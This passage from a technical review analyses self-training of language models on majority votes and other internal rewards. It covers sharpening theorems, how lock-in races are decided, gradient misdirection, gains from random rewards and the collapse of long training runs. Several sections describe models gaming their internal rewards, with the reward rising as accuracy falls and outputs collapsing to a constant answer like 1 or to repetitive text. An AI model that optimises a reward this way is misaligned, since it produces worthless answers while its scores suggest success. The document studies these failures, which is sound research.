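where r(y) is the reward for solution y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This can be checked by substitution. For any policy π, the objective equals β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_new). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no other policy does as well as π_new.

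With the majority-vote reward, r(y) is 1 or 0. The update multiplies the probability of every majority solution by exp(1/β), leaves the others alone, and then rescales everything. If the majority answer had probability p, its new probability is

p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

A full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by exp(1/β), whether or not the answer is right. The probabilities of all solutions that reach this answer increase in the same proportion, so the update doesn't favor sound reasoning over faulty reasoning.

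Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and another wrong answer 25% of the time, and let β be 1. Each full update multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e, about 2.72. If each updated model serves as the reference model for the next update, the probabilities change as follows.

| Full updates | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
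|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The first column of percentages is also the expected reward, so the reward rises from 40% to 93% while accuracy falls from 35% to 4%. If the right answer had been the one that started at 40%, the same updates would have raised accuracy to 93%.

Rewards for confidence have a similar effect, but not always at the same rate. If each answer is a single token and the reward is its log-probability, a full update with β at 1 squares every answer's probability and rescales them to sum to 1. Over three updates, the leading answer goes from 40% to 46%, 58% and 73%, while the right answer goes from 35% to 36%, 34% and 25%. The right answer gains a little at first because the third answer loses more. A vote-based reward lowers both trailing answers by the same proportion.

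He and colleagues extend their argument to other internal rewards. If a more probable solution always gets a higher reward, each update widens its lead, and the wider lead keeps its reward higher. They present this as a proof sketch and say that self-certainty needs separate treatment. They include token entropy, but the two-token example above doesn't meet the condition, since both tokens get the same reward. Their claim that all internal rewards sharpen therefore has stronger theoretical support for votes and sequence probabilities than for rewards based on the shape of the next-token distribution.

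### What the theorem takes for granted

A theorem by He and colleagues extends the single-update result to repeated updates. The policy converges to giving the initial majority answer every time, and the probability of all other answers shrinks by a factor of exp(−1/β) per step. The theorem depends on three conditions that ordinary training may not meet.

In the update derived by He and colleagues, the reference model changes at every step. They write the objective with a general reference model but replace it with the current policy when they derive the update. Developers more often keep the reference model fixed. The penalty then always measures the distance from the original probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and the best policy stays the same as long as the same answer wins the vote. The leading wrong answer's probability stops at 64%, however long training lasts.

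A fixed reference model limits sharpening in principle, but the limit depends on β. It is 83% when β is 0.5, more than 99.99% when β is 0.1, and practically 100% when β is 0.001, the value Shafayat and colleagues use. ScPO changes its reference model, but only once per round. The default settings used by He and colleagues have no KL penalty, so nothing in those runs corresponds to the β in the theorem.

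The stated rate also assumes that every update goes all the way to the best policy. Real training takes one small step and then collects new votes, which the proof by He and colleagues allows for. If each step covers only a fraction f of the distance, it eventually multiplies the remaining probability by 1 − f(1 − exp(−1/β)). With β at 1 and f at 0.1, each step removes about 6% of what remains, compared with 63% for full updates. The proof also requires f to stay above some minimum, but the theorem as stated requires only that the majority's probability keep rising. That would allow the probability to rise by ever smaller amounts and never pass, say, 70%.

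To test the theorem, He and colleagues trained separately on four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 solutions per vote. The majority answer's share of the solutions rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. On one problem, it was 12.7% at the first step, 39.4% at the tenth, 91.1% at the twentieth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. The answer's odds grew about 4.5-fold by the tenth step, 16-fold over the next ten, and about 3.7-fold per ten steps after that. The results support the direction of change the theorem predicts, but not a constant rate.

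The remaining condition is that the majority answer never changes. He and colleagues found that it never did with 1,024 solutions per vote, and they consider votes with their usual eight solutions reasonably stable. How stable an eight-solution vote is depends on how close the leading answers are. In the example with 40%, 35% and 25%, if ties are settled at random, the leading wrong answer wins only 47% of such votes, while the right answer wins 36% and the other wrong answer 17%. Training will therefore often reward the right answer in the first few steps, and that answer may overtake the leading wrong one.

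*PowerFlow* (2026) proves convergence without assuming a stable majority. Its theorem replaces the result of each vote with the average result over all the groups of solutions that the model could have produced. The most likely answer then has the highest reward at every step, and the policy converges to it. But averaging removes the randomness that could let another answer win, and the theorem explicitly does not cover training on sampled votes. Like He and colleagues' theorem, it takes the current policy as the reference model.

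### Sharpening without a vote

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses "sharpening" more broadly, to mean any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher *self-reward*. This is a score that the model itself assigns, such as the log-probability of the whole response. Training can sharpen a model in this sense, and so can low-temperature sampling and greedy decoding, although these two decoding methods work token by token and only approximate the response with the highest score.

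This definition doesn't require accuracy. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* uses the term "sharpening mechanism" only for cases in which the responses with the highest self-reward are also the best ones. In those cases, a model may give high scores to good responses that it rarely produces, because finding the highest-scoring response can take an enormous amount of computation. Training does this computation in advance, so that the model later produces such responses directly. On this view, self-improvement can make information already in the model easier to extract, but can't add information that the model lacks.

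The account by He and colleagues differs in what happens to the score during training. If the original model fixes the self-reward, the best response is also fixed, and training can only approach it more or less closely. In majority-vote training, the current model casts new votes at every step, so an early change in the votes can alter what later steps reward.

The two kinds of sharpening can also favour different answers. Suppose the most probable single solution has a probability of 10% and gives the answer 40, while 20 other solutions have a probability of 2% each and all give 42. The most probable answer is then 42, with 40% in total. Sharpening towards the highest sequence probability would lead to 40, while voting would lead to 42.

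*Self-Improvement in Language Models* cites the successes of earlier self-training methods as evidence that self-reward and quality often go together. Those successes came from particular models and tasks, and the GPQA results above show how weak the connection can be on harder questions. Sharpening helps on a given question only if the answer it favours is right.

### Training on one problem at a time

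He and colleagues looked for this dependence directly. They took 25 random problems from MATH-500 and trained a separate copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each, for 100 passes with eight solutions per pass. Each solution's reward was the average log-probability of its tokens, so the experiment tests sharpening in general, not the theorem about votes. During training, they recorded whether the model's greedy answer was right and whether the highest-reward solution was right.

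On 22 of the 25 problems, training didn't change whether the greedy answer was right. It made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, including when that answer was wrong. On the other three, the greedy answer went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

The reward explains these three cases. On the two problems where the model corrected itself, its greedy answer was wrong at first, but the highest-reward solution among the eight was usually right, so training moved the model towards it. On the problem where the model got worse, the highest-reward solution alternated between right and wrong. A model's greedy answer is only a rough guide to what training will reinforce, because greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and may miss the solution with the highest reward.

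The exact rate of 3 in 25 means little with only 25 problems and one small model. The experiment does show that a model can learn, without outside information, the right answer to a question it initially gets wrong, but only if its own reward already ranks a right solution highly.

### When a question settles on one answer

Majority-vote training adds chance, because the votes in the first few steps can favour an answer that isn't the most likely one. Hwang and colleagues calculated how often this decides the outcome. They call a question *locked in* once one answer reaches a probability of 95%. In the groups they kept training for 300 steps, 1,792 questions had locked in, and no other answer later overtook the winner in any of these.

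They describe training as a race between the two leading answers. At first, their probabilities are close, and a few unusual votes can change which one is ahead. Once one answer has a clear lead, it wins most votes, and each win extends the lead. The winner is therefore usually decided well before the question locks in.

In the simplest case, where each answer has its own logit, the probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

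Φ(−gap / (s√η)).

Here the gap is the initial difference between the two logits, η is the step size, and s measures the randomness of the votes. Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. When the gap is zero, each answer wins half the time. In one simulation with ten answer options, eight samples per vote and a step size of 0.02, the runner-up won 30% of the time. The formula implies that cutting the step size to a quarter would reduce this to about 15%, because with smaller steps the outcome depends on more votes, and chance variations average out.

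This randomness does not favour correct answers. It can let an answer that starts slightly behind overtake the leader, whichever of the two is right. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that Hwang and colleagues tested, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of 500 questions, so a reversal would help on those questions. But if leading answers are right more often than runners-up overall, reversals will reduce accuracy on average.

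In a real network, the answers share parameters, so an update to one answer also changes the others. When training pushes the trailing answers down, it also pulls down whichever of the top two answers has a logit more closely tied to theirs. Hwang and colleagues call this *spillover*. Because of it, the runner-up can be more likely to win than the leader from the start. They measure these connections with a matrix called a *kernel*, which shows how much an update to each answer's logit would move every other logit.

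To test the idea, they used 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, each with ten options. They trained three models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, usually on one question at a time. Before training, they measured each question's kernel, simulated the race 2,000 times and recorded their predictions. They scored the predictions by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The simulations' scores were 0.057 to 0.084 lower, and so better, than those of a statistical model that used only the initial probabilities, even though that model had been fitted to outcomes of the same runs. The formula without spillover matched the results only when the step size was 12 to 40 times larger than the real one.

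A second formula, which includes spillover, gave nearly the same predictions as the simulations and took about a quarter of a second per run. It works only if two answers stay ahead of the rest. When three or more were close, a third answer sometimes won, so the full simulation was needed. Hwang and colleagues could identify most of these cases before training.

The predicted probabilities were less reliable than the ranking of questions they produced. They tended to be too extreme for the two smaller models and were too cautious for the largest. The scores also exclude questions whose outcome was almost certain in advance. More importantly, each answer was a single letter, with no reasoning before it, and the training had no KL penalty. A mathematics model can reach the same answer through many different solutions, and Hwang and colleagues leave that case open. Where the method applies,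 it needs no answer key, so a developer could use it before training to find the questions whose outcome is still uncertain and use a limited supply of labels on those.

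## Why training can work although many of the votes are wrong

Majority-vote training can make a model more accurate than its original majority votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a run on MATH-500 in which Zuo and colleagues reported that training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-sample majority from 66.4% to 85.2%. Single answers from the trained model were also more accurate than the original majority. Sharpening the answers to each question separately would not explain this gain, because it would only turn the leading answer to each question into the only answer. Apart from a few chance reversals, the trained model could then do no better than the original model's votes.

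Taking more votes from the original model would not have closed the gap. He and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 answers per question from two Qwen2.5-Math models. The smaller model's majority was right on 38.4% of questions with 32 answers and 37.3% with 1,024, while its single answers after training were right 48.9% of the time. For the larger model, the 1,024-answer majority reached 50.8% and trained single answers 68.1%. (He and colleagues give the test as AIME 2024, but the trained scores are identical to those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier competition.)

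Zuo and colleagues offer an explanation they call the "lucky hit". When the pseudo-label is wrong, a solution with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's pseudo-labels were at first right only 37% of the time, but 92% of individual rewards were right because its wrong answers were widely scattered. But the model solved about 13% of these problems before training, so giving every solution a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. And when the pseudo-label is wrong, the few mistaken rewards are the ones that push the model towards it.

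### What one question's answer owes to the others

Wilson and colleagues look for the explanation in the parameters that all questions share. The rewards for each question determine a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most increase the probability of the better-rewarded solutions. A training step adds the gradients of all the questions in a batch and moves the parameters once, in the direction of the sum.

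In a test on eight questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question less than twice as much as an equal step along another question's gradient. A question's own contribution becomes tiny when the batch contains dozens of other questions. In batches of 64 to 128, it accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in output for two Qwen3 models. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it accounted for 0.83% in batches of 64 but about 30% in batches of eight.

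In a large batch, a wrong pseudo-label therefore has little effect on its own question. Wilson and colleagues examined 76 questions with wrong majorities from the first training batch of their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They calculated that the update from the whole batch would make right answers more likely on 82% of these questions. The harm from wrong labels depends on whether the errors from many questions add up.

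### Shrinkage and misdirection

To find out, Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority votes with the one that true labels would have produced from the same solutions. They split the majority-vote update into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − s) G_true + E,

where E is at right angles to G_true. The number s is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the true-label step that the votes fail to deliver. Shrinkage alone acts like a smaller step size. The length of E divided by the length of G_true is the *misdirection*, R, and only misdirection turns the update away from the right direction. With no shrinkage and R = 0.25, for example, the update points 14 degrees off course.

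Misdirection depends on how vectors add. A hundred errors of equal size in unrelated directions produce a sum about ten times as long as one error, while a hundred errors in the same direction produce a sum a hundred times as long. For a batch of B questions, of which a share w have wrong majorities,

R² = w k² × (1 + (wB − 1)c_error) / (1 + (B − 1)c_true).

Here k is the typical size of one question's error relative to one question's true gradient. One value of c measures how closely the errors align across questions, and the other measures the same for the true gradients. A value of 0 means no common direction, and 1 means complete alignment. The formula has the same form as the one for correlated votes, but here the correlation is between errors on different questions.

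If the errors on different questions are unaligned (c_error is 0), misdirection approaches 0 as the number of questions, B, grows well beyond 1/c_true, whatever the share of wrong majorities. For example, if half the majorities are wrong, k is 1 and c_true is 0.02, misdirection is 0.50 with 50 questions, 0.29 with 256 and 0.07 with 5,000. If the errors are instead as closely aligned as the true gradients, misdirection is 0.54 with 256 questions and never falls below 0.50, however many questions are used.

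In the cinema example, a model that overlooks the sentence about under-fives makes a mistake on one question. If it overlooks added conditions in many questions, it has a *shared error*, which a larger batch will not remove.

### How closely the updates agree

Wilson and colleagues measured these quantities on five models from the Qwen and Llama families, before any training. They used *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Even two true-label updates differ when they come from different questions, so Wilson and colleagues split the questions into halves and used the agreement between true-label updates as a yardstick. They then corrected for the noise that comes from having a limited number of questions:

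corrected cosine = vote-to-true agreement / √(true-to-true agreement × vote-to-vote agreement).

Sampling error can push this estimate slightly above 1.

| Model | Two true-label updates | Vote update and true-label update | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
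| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

Every interval for the cosine includes 1, so the results are consistent with both kinds of label pushing in the same average direction. The results are less precise for the Llama models. One Llama interval has a lower end just above 0.92, which allows an angle of almost 23 degrees between the two directions.

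The gradient errors had almost no common direction. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between the true gradients of two questions was 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the errors, the averages were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about what purely random rewards produced.

Wilson and colleagues also corrupted true labels in two ways. First, they flipped rewards at random. A reward r that flips with probability q averages (1 − 2q)r + q. Subtracting the group average removes the constant q, so on average the advantages are multiplied by 1 − 2q and keep their signs. Flipping 30% of the rewards should therefore make the update 40% as long without changing its direction. Second, they flipped a similar share by a single rule, marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true-label update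 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

The random flips did not change the direction of the update, but the length rule eventually reversed it. The same was true for the other models. However, these tests measured only the direction of an update at fixed parameters. Wilson and colleagues did not train models on the flipped labels, so the result does not show that a full training run would work with 30% random errors.

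Rewards that favour one kind of solution on every question did worse than the majority vote. A reward based on self-certainty, adjusted for length, had a corrected cosine of 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. The case for voting therefore doesn't necessarily apply to other internal rewards.

### The questions that the comparison leaves out

The main comparison includes only questions on which the model produced both right and wrong solutions. If all 16 solutions are wrong, true labels provide no gradient to compare with, but the vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. For Qwen3-4B-Base, 164 of 256 questions were included. The majority was right on 88 of those 164 and on about 34% of the whole batch, which is also 88 questions. The model therefore apparently never got any of the 92 excluded questions right.

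Wilson and colleagues repeated the comparison with all 256. The corrected cosine was 0.985 (interval 0.940 to 1.073), so the average direction still showed no clear difference. But misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75, and the majority-vote update grew from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the true-label update.

These figures also imply that the part of the update along the true-label direction grew from about 1.06 to 1.44 times the length of the true-label update. Questions for which no solution was right helped push the model in the direction that true labels favoured. They can't have done so by identifying right answers, so the common direction must include something else.

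The model may learn to finish with a readable answer. At the first step, a third of its solutions had no final answer that the program could extract, and both kinds of reward gave those solutions 0. In the run with true labels, the readable share rose from 67% to 84% within eight steps. Zuo and colleagues report results that may reflect the same change. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did worse on the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than on those of middle difficulty (36.3%), and its solutions to the easiest ones averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 624 tokens, and its accuracy on them was 71.2%. A model that learns to finish sooner on one question can do the same on others, even if the pseudo-label it was trained on was wrong.

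### Where the two kinds of training part ways

An increase in readable answers can't easily explain all of the improvement, because a majority vote already ignores solutions without a readable answer. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 29,000 problems and tested it on MATH-500, which had almost no overlap with the training set. The model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66 (19.7%). Drawing new samples from the unchanged model would have corrected about 7% of them. Only 3 of the 68 majority answers that were initially right became wrong. Since the model had not trained on these problems, the corrections must have come from updates on other questions.

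True labels still gave better results. Across all 500 problems, 20 steps of training improved the accuracy of single answers almost as much with votes (23.7 percentage points) as with true labels (26.2). But the accuracy of the 64-sample majority rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with true labels, so votes gave only about a quarter of that gain. The 2.5-point gain with votes is also much smaller than the 19-point rise in the run by Zuo and colleagues, which used a different model and trained directly on the test questions.

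A larger batch did not clearly help. After ten steps on the hardest problems, training on votes in batches of 512 questions gave a majority accuracy of 54.5%, compared with 58.2% for training on true labels, though the interval for the difference just included zero. Small errors may instead build up from step to step. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, far below the 0.400 for true-label updates but above the 0.001 for random rewards. The accumulated error also grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors were unrelated.

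The votes also need to come from the current model. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the same solutions with the original model's majority answers. These were right on 33% of questions, almost as often as the current model's 35%, but they produced only 63% of the true-label step, while the current model's votes produced 98%.

Wilson and colleagues say that matching updates at each step does not guarantee matching results. They trained only one model, with two runs per kind of reward, and stopped after 26 steps. The randomness of the majority-vote model's output rose sharply from step 15, and they did not analyse this phase. They also could not explain why updates from different questions agreed much less at step 10 than before, even with true labels. Their gradient measurements leave out the rescaling that the training software applies to each parameter.

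### Training on wrong majorities

He and colleagues tested more directly whether training on wrong answers to one problem can improve answers to others. They chose six MATH-500 problems on which the solution with the highest internal reward was usually wrong, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each, rewarding average log-probability. Although training kept reinforcing each copy's mistakes on its own problem, the copy's greedy answers to two other problems went from wrong to right.

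Errors could not cancel across a batch here, because each batch held one problem. The two test problems were also the same two that the model had come to answer correctly in the earlier single-problem runs, so a general increase in sharpness could have been enough to produce the right answers. The experiment shows that sharpening carries over from one question to another, but not that this would help on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

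In a larger test, He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer had more than 40% of 64 votes. They then trained the model with eight votes per problem. In a few early steps, the majority answer was right on one or two problems, but after 100 steps it was right on none. The model's votes agreed steadily more on these wrong answers, yet its accuracy on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competitions improved. The researchers attribute the lack of damage to the small training set, which changed the model only locally. Even if that is right, it doesn't explain the improvement.

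Shared parameters can also spread mistakes. When Hwang and colleagues trained models on up to 64 multiple-choice questions at once, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of questions in the sets of 64, compared with 83% when each question had its own copy of the model. Training on questions that settled early pushed the model towards the same letters on the others. An update that favours "B" on one question can favour "B" on the next, whereas a wrong number in one mathematics problem is rarely a plausible answer to another. This may be why errors cancel better in open-ended mathematics, although neither study compared the two formats. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that a small Qwen model learned to solve some AMC problems that its initial majority had got wrong, but got worse at others as training kept rewarding wrong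 answers.

### Gains from random rewards

An improvement after training on votes need not mean that the votes supplied useful information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. The 66.4-to-85.2 result comes from the same model and benchmark. The random-reward figures don't show how much of that rise would have happened anyway, but they do mean that the result needs to be compared with training on random rewards. The 32-problem experiment needs the same comparison.

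*Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations:

- Training algorithms usually *clip* updates, which limits how far one step can change a token's probability. Clipping may favour habits the model already has, such as this model's tendency to reason in the style of computer code.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
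- The effect may depend on the strength of the model. Clipping appears too weak to carry a learning signal, and some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's output is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that random-reward training on strings of random tokens led to sharply different accuracy depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. This happened with OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

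These findings complicate the gradient account. In the measurements by Wilson and colleagues, updates from random rewards have no average direction, so training on them should not improve a model beyond chance. If a model gains 21 points from random rewards, something other than the average direction of the update can improve its score. One proposed cause is clipping, but Wilson and colleagues measured updates at a point where clipping has no effect, so their measurements would not show it.

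Results from other model families are therefore especially useful. Zuo and colleagues found that majority-vote training raised MATH-500 accuracy by 15.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 10.2 for Mistral-Nemo and 10.1 for DeepSeek-Math-7B, compared with 36.7 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 0.8% to zero. Using results from Shafayat and colleagues, Wilson and colleagues calculated that training on majority votes produced about 92% of the gain from training on true labels for a Llama model and 76% for a DeepSeek model, but only 55% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

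Random rewards are less likely to explain the Llama gains, since Llama models improved little or got worse with them in the work that *Checking the Checkers* reviews. But all of these figures are for single answers, which ordinary sharpening can improve. Zuo, He, Wilson and their colleagues used only Qwen models in their comparisons with the original majority, so those comparisons don't show whether training on votes takes other model families beyond that limit.

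## How and why long training runs collapse

When training on majority votes continues for hundreds of steps over a large set of questions, accuracy usually stops rising and then falls, sometimes to almost zero, while the model agrees with itself more than ever. For accuracy to fall that far, the model has to abandon majority answers that were right. Sharpening each question separately can't cause this, because it preserves right majorities as well as wrong ones. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, so a bias can spread from one question to another, as improvements do. One explanation of collapse is that such a bias grows until it overrides the model's answers to individual questions.

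### The Self-Rewarded Training runs

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the majority vote among its 32 solutions to each question, and compared this with training on the true answers. They tested on problems from the AMC, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 competitions. Early in training, the two methods did about equally well. The model's votes also became more accurate, so each round of training supplied better pseudo-labels for the next.

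This did not last on DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Test accuracy peaked at roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed suddenly, just as the average reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. Shafayat and colleagues found that the collapsed model produced random strings of tokens followed by the same answer, such as 1, whatever the question. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen what looked like a sudden improvement, but could have detected the collapse from the KL divergence or the output.

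### One answer to every question

The majority-vote reward compares a solution only with the model's other solutions to the same question. A model therefore gets full marks if it answers every question correctly, if it always gives the same wrong answer to a given question, or if it answers 1 to every question, including the cinema question. Shafayat and colleagues argue that training drifts towards the constant answer when giving it is simpler than solving the problems. The constant answer does earn the maximum reward, but their argument doesn't prove that training must end there.

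The KL penalty does little to prevent it at the strength they used. Suppose the original model answers 1 to some question one time in a thousand. Making that answer certain produces a divergence of ln(1,000), or about 6.9, which costs 0.007 points of reward when β is 0.001. In the cinema example, unanimity gains 0.375 points. (Random text before the answer adds to the divergence, so the real cost is higher.)

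*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) offers a simpler explanation. It attributes the collapse in its own experiments to sharpening, in which training makes each question's most likely answer even more likely. But sharpening also makes correct majority answers permanent, so it can't explain why a model would stop giving them.

A model can also give a constant answer without losing the ability to reason. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the reasoning reaches the right result but every rollout ends with the answer 0. This can happen because the vote counts only final answers. In the cinema example, a model could work out the price correctly, write 0 at the end and still get the full reward, as long as it did so in every rollout.

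Shafayat and colleagues also tried storing the original model's majority answers and using them as pseudo-labels throughout training. This made training much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to training on fresh votes. With stored labels, always answering 1 is no longer a good strategy, because it earns a reward only on questions whose stored label is 1. The result suggests that collapse depends on a loop in which the model changes its votes and the changed votes determine its rewards. Wrong pseudo-labels alone did not cause collapse, since many of the stored labels were wrong.

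### How five internal rewards fail

He and colleagues tested whether better settings or a different internal reward would prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, using 32 solutions to each test problem. With the majority-vote reward, the model at first matched or exceeded a copy trained on true answers. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model's output also became less random faster with votes than with true answers.

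They tuned the settings separately for each of five rewards and found three patterns of failure.

| Reward | What happened | Why the reward allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline, with no collapse in the first pass through the data | It depends only on final answers, so it doesn't directly favour particular wording |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, with no collapse in the first pass | It measures distance from a uniform distribution, which favours likely tokens less aggressively |
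| Sequence probability | Very short solutions | Each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1 |
| Average log-probability | Repetitive text | Repeated text is easy to predict, which raises the average |
| Low token entropy | Repetitive text | The model is nearly certain of each next token while it repeats itself |

Repetition can raise a solution's average log-probability without improving the answer. If a solution has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and the model adds 400 tokens of repeated text with an average of −0.01, the average for the whole solution rises to about −0.11. He and colleagues suggest that dividing by length would probably reduce the bias towards short solutions. But the average log-probability already divides by length, and it was one of the two rewards that led to repetition. Correcting for length may therefore reduce the bias towards short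 solutions but encourage repetition.

He and colleagues measured the decline with *reward accuracy*, the share of rewards that match the ones true answers would have given. It can start high even when many pseudo-labels are wrong, because a wrong answer that differs from a wrong pseudo-label still correctly gets a reward of 0. These are the "lucky hits" that Zuo and colleagues described, and they disappear as the model's answers converge. When every solution to a question gives the same wrong answer, each one gets a reward of 1 when it should get 0. He and colleagues place the point of collapse where reward accuracy falls below 1%, when the majority answer is almost never right.

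Tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. He and colleagues varied settings including the sampling temperature, the number of solutions per question, the strength of the KL penalty and the *mini-batch size* (the amount of data used for each parameter update). Performance eventually declined in nearly every configuration. When they combined the choices that had made training most stable, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

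Smaller mini-batches and more solutions per question both made collapse come sooner. With more solutions, the vote more accurately identifies the answer the model currently gives most often. The pseudo-label then changes less from step to step, and training pushes more steadily towards the same answer.

The best-supported finding about long runs is that accuracy rises and then falls. Two separate groups observed this with Qwen models of different sizes and generations, and a wide search for better settings did not prevent it. The differences between the five rewards are less certain, since He and colleagues compared them on a single 1.7-billion-parameter model. Both groups trained on the DAPO collection, so the typical number of steps before collapse may differ for other collections.

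### The number and difficulty of the questions

He and colleagues next trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO, ranging from 32 to 16,384 questions. Every run lasted 600 steps of 32 questions each, so the total amount of training was the same. Runs with 32 or 128 questions were stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 questions from three random starting points. The model never collapsed with 32 questions and always did with 512.

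Questions came up more often in smaller sets. In 600 steps, the model went through a set of 32 questions 600 times, a set of 512 about 37 times, and a set of 16,384 only slightly more than once. A typical question in the largest set contributed to one or two updates, far too few to make the vote on that question nearly unanimous. The model's growing agreement on new questions must have come mainly from training on other questions, which is hard to explain if collapse happens separately for each question.

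Training directly on test problems, which usually involves small sets, was stable in both groups' experiments. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, the reward and the true accuracy both rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved too. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For nearly every problem, the model ended up giving the same answer on every attempt, as the reward encourages, but the answers still differed between problems and accuracy stayed high.

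The two groups explain this stability differently. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model soon becomes unanimous on a small set, and training then stops changing the model. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the votes are divided, so training continues to push the model toward agreement. He and colleagues suggest that small sets change the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 questions, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was 0.057, and with 512 questions it was about twice that. This difference fits the second explanation, but it doesn't show whether the larger change caused the collapse or resulted from it.

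The difficulty of the questions matters as well as their number. Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse earlier on DAPO than on MATH-12K, an easier collection. They then trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, choosing questions either by the original model's accuracy or, without using any true answers, by the size of the majority among its answers. Training remained stable through three passes, and accuracy roughly matched that of training on all of DAPO with true answers. A third of DAPO is still more than 5,000 questions, about ten times the number at which He and colleagues' smaller model always collapsed, so a limit of a few hundred questions is not a general rule. The limit seems to depend on how consistent the model's answers are at the start.

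### Differences between models

He et al. compared four models from two families. In each family, one was a *base model*, trained only to predict text, and the other was also trained on example answers, a step called *supervised fine-tuning*.

- Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, fell to almost zero reward accuracy by step 200.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a fine-tuned model, stayed above 80% throughout.
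- Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, collapsed by step 40.
- Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned model, improved at first and collapsed later.

Both base models collapsed sooner than their fine-tuned counterparts, and both started with more random output, meaning they were less confident. But fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more accurate, so this comparison can't separate the effect of confidence from that of accuracy. The DeepSeek model complicates He and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable. They showed that one small base model collapses under nearly every setting they tried, but the fine-tuned DeepSeek model did not collapse while they were training it.

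With settings that speed up collapse, seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families took between 14 and 195 steps to cross the 1% line. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more from training on true answers, so He and colleagues propose time to collapse as a diagnostic.

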